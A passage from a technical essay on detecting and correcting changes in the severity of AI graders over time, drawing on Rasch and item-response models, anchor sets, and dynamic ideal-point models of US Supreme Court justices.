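| Stricter (threshold 0.5) | 18% | 38% | 62% | 39% |
| Less discriminating (discrimination 0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% | 50% |

The stricter grader and the less discriminating one can't be told apart by their scores on the item of quality 1, but on the item of quality −1 the stricter grader's score falls and the less discriminating grader's rises. The less discriminating grader now separates these items less clearly, although its average score on them hasn't changed.

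### What the models add to a comparison of averages

One advantage is that the models allow for the ends of the scale. Suppose both versions of a grader score the same answers during an overlap, and the old one passes 50% and the new one 38%. The chatbot then improves a great deal, and the new version passes 92%. Adding back the 12-point gap would mean that the old version would have passed 104%, which is impossible. On the logit scale the gap is 0.5, and adding 0.5 logits to 92% gives 95%. (If the answers differ in quality, the operator has to convert the probability for each one and then average.)

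The models also give a standard error for each severity, which depends on the number of items and on how likely each is to pass. With 100 verdicts on items of known quality that each have a 50% chance of passing, the standard error is 0.2 logits. With a 95% chance, it rises to 0.46, because almost any grader would pass those items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of AI models. If an AI model is much better or worse than those used to calibrate an anchor set, the set may have too few items near that model's level to measure it precisely.

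Misfit statistics show where the model's predictions fail. A standardized residual is the gap between the actual and expected scores, divided by the standard deviation the model predicts. Outfit, the average of the squared residuals, should be about 1. Suppose a grader scores 20 items that should each pass 95% of the time. Each pass adds 0.05 to the sum of squares and each fail adds 19, so one fail gives an outfit of 1 and two give 1.9. A related statistic, infit, gives more weight to items whose verdict was in doubt, so a few surprises on easy items affect it less.

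If a new version of the grader is as severe as the old one but has a much higher outfit statistic, it is either ranking the items differently or scoring them more randomly. Having the new version score the same items twice would show which.

### Testing whether a version treats some items differently

A grader may be stricter on some kinds of item than its overall severity predicts. Psychometricians call this **differential functioning**. Its absence is **invariance**, which means that the same difficulties and qualities hold for every grader. To test for differential functioning, the analyst adds an interaction term:

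log-odds = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold − interaction of this grader with this kind of item

If the interaction is 0, overall severity is enough. Gemma's new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so modeling it would require an interaction between version and quality.

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted such a term for each combination of nine AI graders and ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. Only about nine would be significant by chance at the 10% level, the loosest the paper marks. In a larger set of comments, 82 of 126 interactions between a grader and the group that a comment targeted were significant. All nine graders flagged comments about Muslims more readily than each grader's overall severity predicted. If such comments became more common, the graders would therefore flag more than the comments' severity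 on the human scale would suggest, even though no grader had changed. With almost 6,000 comments, however, an interaction can be significant but too small to matter, so the operator should also check its size.

They also tested the effect of reversing the order of the questions in the prompt. They kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings and estimated each grader's severity separately for the two orders. With the order reversed, four of the nine graders became significantly stricter about applying the labels. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful response fell by almost half. An operator could use the same design to compare two versions of a grader instead of two question orders.

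### What studies of AI graders have tested

Apart from Sunkavalli's audit, the recent item-response studies of AI graders compare graders or conditions at one point in time rather than following one grader across versions.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, preprint first posted in February 2026) tested seven graders on text and images. Each grader scored the same items with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. In the paper's graded response model, each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds, but an item's quality is the same under all four.

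They measured how much quality varied among items with the same mark, then how much that figure changed from prompt to prompt. They considered a change of up to 10% acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, the change was 6% with GPT-4o and 60% with GPT-4o-mini. No grader met their standards for consistency and precision on every criterion.

Choi and colleagues fit a separate model to each grader and assume that its estimates of item quality center on zero. An operator who used this design to compare two versions of a grader could miss a uniform change in severity. If the new version became stricter by the same amount on every item, its thresholds would rise, but its quality estimates would stay about the same. To compare severity, the operator has to fit both versions in one model, with one quality estimate for each item.

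In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, a workshop paper from May, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) modeled whether graders gave the right label to students' science answers. Their model estimates each grader's ability, instead of its severity, and how difficult each answer is to grade. They tested 17 open-weight graders on two datasets. Ability estimates from two random halves of the answers correlated above 0.99. Difficulty estimates from two halves of the graders correlated at 0.79, so they are usable but noisier.

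On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma 3 12B graded 16.6% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B graded 2.1% correctly. Accuracy is low partly because the method ranks as hardest the answers these graders most often got wrong, so the differences between graders are more informative. But a grader's ability can't show whether it became stricter, because a grader that wrongly fails good answers can have the same ability as one that wrongly passes bad ones.

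In their August preprint, Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine AI graders they compared with people applied the labels more readily than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to apply the labels less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. The researchers mention changes in training over time as one possible reason, but they can't test this with their data, which cover different models rather than successive versions of the same model.

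In the preprint *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues examined whether AI graders and people struggle with the same cases. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to eight human raters' scores for 1,600 news summaries and another to 17 AI graders' scores for the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. For each summary and criterion, they also calculated the average distance between the actual scores and those the model predicted. This measure, which they call residual hardness, had a correlation of 0.145 between people and AI graders.

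The mismatch was greatest for consistency (whether the source article supports the summary). The study classed 75% of consistency cases as hard for the AI graders and 51% as hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Part of the low correlation may be noise, because residual hardness for people is estimated from eight scores per case and quality from 32. Both models fitted well overall, so an operator who checks only overall fit could miss large differences on particular criteria. Like the May study, this one used a fixed panel and did not test change over time.

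### One dimension of quality

All the formulas above assume that a single number describes an item's quality. Suppose instead that a grader's verdict depends on soundness and novelty, and that the new version changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.75 for soundness and 0.25 for novelty, as in the earlier example of two proposals. The anchors have 2 for soundness and 0 for novelty, and the live items have the reverse.

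| | Log-odds of a pass, old version | Log-odds of a pass, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Live items | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A one-dimensional model would estimate from the anchors that the new version is 0.5 logits more lenient. It would then subtract 0.5 from the live items' log-odds and estimate their quality as 0 instead of 1. The operator would see a one-logit decline in quality even though the live items were as good as before.

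*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* acknowledges this limit in its own model. A model with several dimensions can help only if the anchors vary on each one. Here the anchors never score above 0 for novelty, so they can't show whether the weight on novelty has changed.

### Independent errors

The models also assume that once quality, difficulty and severity are fixed, the errors in different scores are unrelated. Repeated calls to the same grader break this assumption, because the grader tends to repeat its mistakes. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two calls were enough for a reproducible score, but further calls did not make the scores more accurate. If the operator enters five calls as five independent scores, the model's estimate of the item's quality will appear more certain than the evidence justifies.

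Different models share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a preprint, tested nine graders from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

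effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more graders with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine graders were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. Most of this overlap remained after Kohli allowed for some pairs being harder than others. However, people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible judgments that the majority rejected.

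If a model treats nine such graders as independent, its standard errors for quality will be too small by a factor of about two. More seriously, the model will count a shared mistake as quality. If every grader overrates long answers and a chatbot starts to write longer ones, its estimated quality will rise, and the misfit statistics will not show the error because the graders agree.

A grader can give precise quality estimates without measuring what people mean by quality. Choi and colleagues estimated what share of the variation in quality estimates came from differences between items rather than estimation error. For images, that share was at least 80% for every grader, but the graders' scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The image scores were also generally more sensitive to small changes in the prompt than the text scores were.

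Shared errors matter less when the operator only wants to know how two versions of a grader differ in severity. If both versions score the same answers and overrate them by the same amount, the error cancels when their scores are compared.

Cong and colleagues' short-answer study handles another kind of dependence, in which a grader is unusually accurate or inaccurate on all answers to one question. Their model gives each grader a separate adjustment for each question. This does not help with mistakes that graders share. To measure those, the operator needs trusted labels for some items, because agreement alone can't show whether the graders' shared judgment is correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes using these labels to measure the correlation between graders' errors.

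### Equal discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all graders separate items equally sharply. Suppose the new version has half the discrimination of the old one, as in the earlier table, and the operator uses only good anchors, of quality 1. The anchors' pass rate falls from 73% to 62%, so the Rasch model estimates that the new version is 0.5 logits stricter. But if the live items are weak, with quality −1, their pass rate rises from 27% to 38%. After correcting for the estimated strictness, the model estimates their quality as 0, a false improvement of one logit.

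The graded response model would avoid this mistake, but it needs anchors of varied quality and more data. In their short-answer study, Cong and colleagues decided against a separate discrimination parameter for each answer because there were many answers and only 17 graders had judged each one.

### Item values that hold across versions

To compare versions over a long period, an operator can estimate the quality of the anchors once and then keep those values fixed, which is called **fixed-parameter calibration**. Each new version scores the anchors, and the operator estimates only its severity and discrimination. The operator can then use these estimates and the new version's scores on live items to place the quality of those items on the original scale.

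*Growing Pains*, a 2026 preprint by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, tested this method on more than 400 AI models that answered benchmark questions. The study used no graders because the questions have right answers. The method holds the properties of old questions fixed, adds new question sets one at a time and places all the models on one scale. With 100 anchor questions from each set, it predicted a model's accuracy on the full set to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error stayed about the same as more sets were added.

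This supports the arithmetic of the method, but it does not test change over time. Habba and colleagues added existing sets of questions in random order, so nothing could drift between one step and the next. Two of their other results are useful for graders. Anchors that covered the whole range of questions worked much better than those with the highest discrimination. On one collection of benchmarks, the method became reliable only with about 100 reference models, so an operator with five graders can't expect equally good estimates of the anchors' properties, especially if the item-response model has several dimensions.

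Fixing the anchors' quality values assumes that each anchor has the same quality for the new version as for the old one. That assumption fails if some anchors have leaked into the new version's training data, because the item-response model would count memorized scores as a change in severity.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) proposes a less demanding approach. It fits a separate model to each period, then shifts and stretches one scale until the anchors, as a group, line up with their positions on the other. Individual anchors may move as long as the set as a whole stays stable. If half the anchors become 0.3 logits easier for the new version and half become 0.3 logits harder, the link can still be right, but it will be wrong if most of the changes go in one direction.

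### The circle in choosing stable anchors

Testing each anchor and keeping only the stable ones doesn't solve this, because the test is circular. An anchor is stable if its score changes by no more than the grader's severity did, and the operator needs stable anchors to measure the change in severity.

Suppose there are five anchors, A to E. With the new version of the grader, the log-odds of a pass stay the same for A, B and C and fall by 1 for D and E. Two explanations fit the scores exactly. Either the new version is as severe as the old one and treats D and E differently, or it is 1 logit stricter and treats A, B and C differently.

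A common procedure, called purification, starts with all the anchors, drops those that deviate most and estimates severity again from the rest. Here the average change is −0.4, so D and E deviate by 0.6 and the others by 0.4. Dropping D and E gives an estimate of no change in severity. The procedure relies on most anchors being stable. That may be false if A, B and C were on a public website and D and E were private, because the new version may have memorized the public anchors and become stricter on everything else.

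Sachdeva and Boudol had to make a similar choice when they compared people's scale with AI graders' scale. They lined up the two by giving the sentiment question the same difficulty on both, so the gap mentioned earlier between people and AI graders appeared at the questions about violence and genocide. If they had lined up the genocide question instead, the same data would have shown that the sentiment question was less difficult for AI graders. The distance between the questions is the same either way, but the data can't show which question's difficulty differs between the two groups.

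*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* removes anchors whose estimates have not converged. This catches failed calculations but doesn't test whether an anchor is stable.

The operator's reason for trusting particular anchors must come from outside the new scores. For example, the operator can keep some anchors private and decide before the upgrade to use them to estimate the new version's severity. If someone has edited the prompt's instructions on conciseness, the operator also has a good reason not to link the versions through their conciseness scores.

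### Should the data fit the model?

Researchers disagree about what to do when a Rasch model fits badly. Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition, in which the data have to fit the model. They take a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the graders or the concept being measured, and would rewrite a question or merge its marks before adding parameters to the model. If the data do fit, the difference between two versions is a single number that applies to every item, which is what an operator needs for a correction.

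Choi and colleagues instead extend the model to match how graders behave. They reject equal discrimination as too restrictive because prompts may differ in how sharply they separate items. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* adds terms for an answer's position, its length and whether it comes from the grader's own model family. On a chatbot benchmark, the family term was 0.41 logits, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 60%. The paper gives no interval for this figure. Such a term can separate favoritism from real quality only if graders from other families also score the same answers.

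The Rasch approach is best suited to designing a marking scheme. If a pilot shows that two criteria overlap or that graders never use one of the marks, the team can fix the problem before collecting scores. The approach is less suitable for live traffic, because an operator can't redesign users' questions, and removing items that fit the model badly may remove the ones on which the new version behaves differently.

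Extended models can describe those differences, but each new term needs data to support it. If every combination of version and item had its own term, the model would fit perfectly and could no longer separate severity from quality. Even with only a few interactions, a version's overall change in severity depends on the mix of inputs, as do the response effects discussed earlier.

An operator can reasonably start with the Rasch model, check where it fits badly, and add a term only if there is a plausible reason for the misfit. The operator can then use both models to predict each grader version's pass rate on the same mix of inputs. If both models give a change of about 8 percentage points, the choice between them hardly matters. If one gives 2 points and the other 12, the operator should have the old and new versions score a random sample of current items before correcting any scores.

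## Models in which a grader's standards move over time

The item-response models described so far give each version of a grader one severity. If a grader's standards may shift while its name stays the same, a more flexible model can give it a separate severity for every period.

Suppose the same three graders score a different set of items each week for a year. If each grader's severity is constant, the graders link all 52 weeks, so scores from different weeks can be compared. If severity can differ every week, the model treats each grader as 52 separate graders, and nothing links one week's scores to another's. The scores then can't show how quality changed from week to week. To estimate that change, the model needs either a rule for how fast severity can move or extra scores that link the weeks.

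### Justices as graders

Political scientists face the same problem when they study votes on the US Supreme Court, with justices in place of graders and cases in place of items. If the justices cast more conservative votes this year than last, they may have become more conservative, or the cases they hear may have changed.

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, modeled 3,450 non-unanimous cases that 29 justices decided in the terms from 1953 to 1999. (A term is the Court's working year.) Their formula for a single vote is

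probability of a vote to reverse the lower court = Φ(α + β × θ)

Here θ is the justice's position in that term, with higher values being more conservative. The parameters α and β describe the case. A higher α makes every justice more likely to reverse. β measures how strongly the vote depends on the justice's position, and is positive if conservatives favor reversal and negative if liberals do. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 1 gives 84%.

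What makes the model dynamic is its rule for θ, called a **random walk**:

position this term = position last term + random step

The steps have a mean of zero and a variance that the researchers choose in advance. A variance of 0 keeps each justice in one place for life, while a very large variance makes each term's position unrelated to the last. Martin and Quinn chose 0.1, so a typical step is about 0.3. They used 0.001 for William Douglas, who was far to the left and heard few cases late in his career.

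Under this rule, the estimate for a term with few cases also uses information from the terms around it, so the estimates were almost always more precise than those from a separate model for each term. They also show how justices' positions changed over their careers. Harry Blackmun, for example, began well to the right of center and retired as one of the most liberal justices on the Court.

The assumed variance affects how much movement appears. Several justices still showed clear trends when the variance was 0.01, but their positions were almost constant when it was near 0.001. Goodness of fit is only a limited guide to choosing the variance, since the dynamic model classified 76% of votes correctly and the model with constant positions classified 74%.

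### When all the justices move together

Suppose a court has three justices, and every case separates them equally sharply. The model then simplifies to

probability of a conservative vote = Φ(position − cutpoint)

The cutpoint is the position at which a justice is equally likely to vote either way. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that all the cases in a term have the same cutpoint, and that it is 0 in the first term.

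| | Justice A | Justice B | Justice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the first term | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conservative votes in the first term | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Conservative votes in the second term | 31% | 69% | 93% |

All three justices may have moved 0.5 to the right. Or they may have stayed where they were while the cutpoint moved 0.5 to the left, because the Court was hearing cases in which the liberal side asked for more. They may also have moved 1.5 to the right while the cutpoint moved 1 to the right. Each of these explanations gives exactly the percentages in the table.

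If only B's votes had changed, to 69%, they would show that B had moved relative to A and C. Blackmun's shift is convincing because a change in the docket that affected every justice alike would not have changed his place among his colleagues.

When all the justices appear to move together, the modeling assumptions have to divide the movement between the justices and the docket. Martin and Quinn assume that α for every case, in every term, comes from the same bell curve centered on zero. A docket that leans to one side is therefore unlikely under the model, but so is a large step by every justice, and the estimate is a compromise. In the simplified example, if the first term's positions are known, the share of the movement that goes to the justices is

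*n* / (*n* + *J* / *v*)

where *n* is the number of cases in the second term, *J* is the number of justices and *v* is the step variance. With 70 cases and three justices, the same votes give these results:

| Step variance | Share assigned to the justices | Share assigned to the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 98% |

With nine justices and a variance of 0.1, the model attributes 44% of the shift to the justices. If the docket stayed shifted for years, that share would exceed 90% by the third term. A larger docket also raises the share. With 700 cases a term and three justices, it would be 96%, whether or not the justices had moved.

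The older Baum correction makes nearly the opposite assumption. As Martin and Quinn describe it, the correction takes the median change in the justices' voting percentages from one term to the next and subtracts that median from each justice's change. In the example, the changes are 15, 19 and 9 percentage points, so subtracting 15 leaves 0, +4 and −6. The method treats the common movement as an effect of the docket, even if all three justices became more conservative.

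### Bridging with old cases

Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that the Martin and Quinn scores show changes in the docket as changes in the Court. In the American Political Science Association's *Law & Courts Newsletter* (2021), he points to the early 1970s, when the scores for the Court's median justice move sharply to the right, close to their most conservative point since the Second World War. In those years the Court legalized abortion in *Roe v. Wade* and struck down the death penalty as states then applied it in *Furman v. Georgia*. Bailey's own scores also move to the right after President Nixon appointed four justices, but they still show a relatively moderate Court.

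Two famous decisions can't show where the Court stood on everything else, but they are hard to reconcile with a court near its conservative peak. The choice of scores also affects how the more recent Court looks, since as of 2021 its median was quite moderate by historical standards in Martin and Quinn's scores but relatively conservative in Bailey's.

In the newsletter, Bailey writes that the Martin and Quinn model assumes an ideologically constant docket. On his website, *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021), he writes more precisely that the model assumes cutpoints come from a common distribution across years. The three-justice example shows that this assumption allows the docket to move a little. But if the movement lasts, the model attributes nearly all of it to the justices, which is the error Bailey objects to. He also reports that the two sets of scores correlate fairly highly and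 often lead to the same conclusions.

Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, proposed adding information that links one period to another, a method called **bridging**. For instance, justices often say in their opinions whether an earlier case was rightly decided. Suppose that in the example's second term, B takes a position on many cases from the first. B should take the conservative side in about 69% of them if B has moved, but in about 50%, as before, if only the docket has moved.

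Other bridges come from the content of the cases. Upholding the death penalty for 16-year-olds is more conservative than upholding it for 18-year-olds, so the model can require the cutpoint for the first case to lie to the right of the cutpoint for the second. This kind of bridge can also connect people who never voted on the same question. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the Act of 1964, so its cutpoint lies further to the left. Senator Fritz Hollings voted for the 1991 Act, which is evidence that he was then to the left of where Senator James Eastland was when he voted against the 1964 Act.

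The 2021 version of Bailey's scores uses 2,380 positions that justices took on earlier cases, about one for every 35 votes they cast. It also uses 360 Supreme Court cases whose order he could judge, and more than 43,000 positions that presidents and members of Congress took on the Court's cases. Each kind of bridge has a counterpart for AI graders:

| Bridge between terms | Counterpart for an AI grader |
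|---|---|
| A justice takes a position on an earlier case | The current grader rescores an old item |
| One case is known to be more conservative than another | One answer is a copy of another with an error added |
| A president or senator takes a position on a case | A person or a second grader scores the same item |

The middle row is useful if the old grader no longer runs. Suppose an answer scored 70 in March, and in April a copy with an added factual error scores 75. The copy is worse, so the grader must have become more than 5 points more lenient on this answer, apart from noise. This comparison gives only a lower limit on the change. If the copy had scored 65, the grader could have become more lenient, become stricter, or stayed the same.

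Bridges also have weaknesses. Justices choose which old cases to discuss, and those may not be typical. A justice may also accept an old ruling that they opposed at the time out of respect for precedent, which would look like a change of position. With an AI grader, selecting the old items at random and hiding their earlier scores avoids both problems. These are the same precautions used for anchors.

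### What the scores can support

Kevin Quinn, one of the dynamic model's creators, has warned against reading too much into such scores. *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) discusses three common problems: extrapolating across time, treating the distances between scores as meaningful, and equating the scores with ideology.

The same shift can change justices' votes by different amounts, so distances need careful interpretation. In the three-justice example, a shift of 0.5 raises B's rate of conservative votes by 19 percentage points but C's by only 9.

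Naming what the scale measures needs similar care. Ho and Morse (2017) point out in *New Measurement Technologies* that a justice's position might reflect a view about how judges should decide cases instead of a political preference. In the same way, what looks like a grader's severity might be a tendency to give long answers lower scores, and its estimated severity would then rise whenever answers got longer.

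The debate over the docket is unsettled. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) review this family of models in *Measuring Political Preferences* and describe three concerns: the circularity of using votes to predict votes, possible strategic voting by judges, and the number of dimensions. They don't list a changing docket as a concern.

Martin and Quinn leave unanimous cases out of their court studies, partly because those cases give no information about how the justices differ. It would be a mistake for an operator to do the same with graders. When all graders become stricter, more items fail unanimously, and dropping those items hides part of the change. In the three-justice example, B's share of conservative votes rises from 50% to 69% over all cases, but only to about 63% over the non-unanimous cases.

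### How much human scorers drift

Researchers on educational testing, unlike court scholars, have usually had essays with trusted scores. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, studied an exam for US high school students in which each essay normally gets only one score, so the scorers have no shared essays to connect them. A panel of experienced scorers therefore agreed on scores for a set of benchmark essays, which all the other scorers then scored during their normal work.

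The study examines whether a scorer's severity, accuracy and use of particular marks change over time. Its term for these changes is DRIFT, short for "Differential Reader Functioning over Time". An operator monitoring an AI grader could track the same three things on an anchor set.

Scorers' severity can change quickly. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) cites a study in which trained scorers' severity differed from day to day over seven days of scoring. It cites another in which judges of dramatic performances changed in severity over a month, regardless of their expertise.

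Park compared two kinds of model using monthly data from long-term scorers on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test. The item-response model places essays on a continuous scale of quality. The latent class signal detection model assumes that each essay belongs to one of a few classes, such as the four levels of a marking scheme. It estimates how clearly each scorer tells the classes apart and where the scorer draws the line between marks.

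In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately the signal detection model assigned essays to classes, while changes in discrimination had more. The model can adjust for a scorer whose severity changes because it estimates where each scorer sets the boundaries between scores. A raw average doesn't make this adjustment, so severity drift can still distort it.

Park also found that item-response models detected both kinds of drift even in data generated by the signal detection model. But they underestimated discrimination when the data did not follow a bell curve. A change in the input mix can change the distribution's shape. If a chatbot's answers went from evenly spread to mostly excellent with a few failures, an operator using an item-response model might wrongly conclude that the grader had become worse at telling them apart.

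In a well-run testing program, the total effect can be small. The Measurement Incorporated study mentioned earlier found a cumulative effect of less than one scaled point over three successive administrations of a multi-state test from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers measured these changes using answers that experts had already scored, so they could detect a change that affected every scorer.

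A random walk with small steps is a reasonable model of scorers like these, but a poor one of an AI grader whose operator switches to a new version overnight.

### What smoothing does to a version change

If an operator applies the court model to live scores alone, the result depends mostly on the model's assumptions. With one grader, 1,000 items a week and a step variance of 0.1, the earlier formula assigns 99% of any uniform fall in scores to the grader, even if the chatbot caused all of it. This is because the model assumes that the average item is the same every week, and 1,000 items give that assumption great weight.

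Anchors solve that problem, but smoothing can still distort the result. Suppose a new version of the grader is 8 points stricter from the start of week 5, while the chatbot stays the same. Each week the operator measures the grader's severity on anchors with a standard error of 2 points. For simplicity, assume the measurements happen to be exactly right. The operator then fits a random walk to them with a step variance of 2, so a typical step is 1.4 points, and adds the estimated severity back to the live average.

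| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live average | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Severity measured on anchors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Severity, random walk | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Adjusted average, random walk | 70.5 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Adjusted average, one severity per version | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

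A jump of 8 points is almost six times the random walk's typical step, so the walk spreads the jump over the neighboring weeks. The chatbot appears to improve for a month, get 5.4 points worse in week 5 and then slowly recover. Engineers who had released an update that week might well have withdrawn it.

A live dashboard can't use later weeks to estimate earlier ones, so it would not show the false improvement before week 5. After a long stable period, the same random walk would give adjusted averages of 66, 68, 69 and 69.5 in weeks 5 to 8. The operator would see a sudden fall of 4 points and a recovery, even though the chatbot had not changed.

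Estimating one severity for each version avoids both errors, but it fails if the change is gradual. Suppose instead that severity rises by 1 point a week, from 0 to 7, as it might if a provider moved traffic to a new model in stages. A model with one step at week 5 would estimate a severity of 1.5 before it and 5.5 after it. The chatbot's true score stayed at 70, but it would appear to fall from 71.5 to 68.5 over the first four weeks, jump back to 71.5 and fall again. The random walk would stay within 1 point of the truth throughout.

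An operator can combine the two approaches by making the step variance small in ordinary weeks and very large in the week when a new version arrives. The model then estimates the jump from the anchors without spreading it across neighboring weeks, and can still follow slow drift before and after. But the large variance also removes the link between the two versions, so the size of the jump is unknown without anchors or overlapping scores.

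### Known and unknown dates

Justice Robert Jackson left the Supreme Court for the 1945–46 term to serve as chief US prosecutor at the Nuremberg trial, and scholars disagree about whether the experience made him more conservative. Ho and Morse studied this with a dated break, estimating one position for him before Nuremberg and another after it. His estimated position moved from near the middle of the Court to its right edge.

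That comparison alone could mislead, because a justice who drifted steadily to the right for 12 years would also have different averages before and after any date in the middle. Ho and Morse therefore also fitted a dynamic model with separate trends for the two periods, and it too showed a substantial shift to the right. An operator can likewise check whether severity was already changing before the new version arrived.

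When a change is silent, the operator has no date to enter. A **change-point model** estimates the date by trying each possible one and comparing how well the resulting steps fit. In the eight-week example, placing the 8-point step a week too early would make one week's estimate wrong by about four standard errors, so the right week would be clear from the data. If the step were only 2 points, the same mistake would make that estimate wrong by about one standard error, and dates two or three weeks apart might fit almost equally well.

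Searching for a date, like repeated testing, makes false alarms more likely. If the operator tests each of the seven possible dates at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 35%. The test needs a stricter threshold, or the operator can search only dates with independent evidence of a change, such as a flag from an identity test or an entry in the provider's changelog.

In 1937, Justice Owen Roberts appeared to change sides while President Roosevelt was threatening to add justices to the Supreme Court. Ho and Quinn (2009), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, examined whether the change was abrupt or gradual. According to Ho and Morse, their later work found that Roberts moved sharply to the left and then gradually back to the right. A model with a single permanent step would have missed his return. A provider may likewise introduce a fault and then repair it, so an operator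 should allow for more than one change.

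## When new inputs change how an unchanged grader performs

Most of the methods so far assume that the grader and its inputs can change separately. In the simplest formula, a score is quality plus leniency, and leniency depends only on the grader. But a grader can score one kind of item accurately and another 10 points too high. New inputs can then change its average leniency even if its response function stays the same. This can happen because the inputs are unfamiliar, because somebody selected them for their high scores, or because the grader reads other items alongside the one it is scoring.

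### Why old anchors miss a loss of validity

Suppose people and a grader each judge 100 customer chats in March and another 100 in June, when many of the customers are new. In June the grader also rescores the March chats.

| | People pass | Grader passes | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March chats | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| March chats, rescored in June | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
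| June chats | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 70% |

The grader's pass rate is 60% throughout, and the anchors give the same result in June as in March. Only the human labels on the June chats show that the grader now makes three times as many mistakes. If 25 of those mistakes were wrong passes and five were wrong fails, the grader would pass 80% of the June chats, and the operator would see a 20-point improvement that the human labelers did not find.

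### Prompts tuned to earlier chats

Kleinkop and colleagues deliberately caused a loss of validity. A grader rated a stream of 500 turns from online-shopping chats from 1 to 5, and the researchers supplied the human rating for each turn immediately. At scheduled points, a program used recent human ratings to improve the grader's prompt, for example by rewriting the marking scheme or adding worked examples. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns.

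The program could revise the prompt at turn 163 and not again until turn 265, so the same grader scored the inputs before and after the change. The table shows its average distance from the human rating in the "Low–First" streams. The figures for the original prompt are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Model | Prompt | Turns 164–214 | Turns 215–265 |
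|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Original, never revised | about 0.83 | about 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Marking scheme rewritten | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Prompt rewritten and examples added | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 | Original, never revised | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 | Marking scheme rewritten | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples added | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The original GPT prompt did better on the later turns, so they were not harder in general. Performance fell most for the rewritten marking schemes, which had fitted the earlier turns best. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this consistent with overspecialized prompts but don't claim to have proved it. Each figure is a median of three streams with only 51 turns per period, so small differences in the table mean little.

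All 12 tested combinations of model and revision method lost part of their advantage over the original prompt immediately after the change. By the end of the stream, all had an advantage, but it was usually smaller than before the change.

Revising the marking scheme sooner reduced the error. In one test with GPT, the program rewrote the scheme whenever the average error over 20 newly rated turns reached 0.4. The overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. Few operators could copy this exactly, because it needs an immediate and reliable human rating for every turn.

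Each revised prompt is also a new grader, so an operator who restores validity this way has to rescore old items after each revision to keep the trend comparable. The fixed schedule allows up to six revisions in 500 turns.

### Do trained graders go out of date?

Some operators train a small model specifically to grade. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such graders still work when newer models write the answers. The graders saw one right and one wrong answer to a mathematics problem and had to pick the right one in either order. The study used weaker models such as Gemma 2 as the older generation and stronger ones such as Gemma 3 as the newer.

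The study trained each of three base models in three ways, which makes nine comparisons. The table gives percentage-point changes in accuracy, calculated from the paper's results on problems the graders had not seen in training.

| Comparison | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Graders trained on older answers: newer answers minus older ones | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
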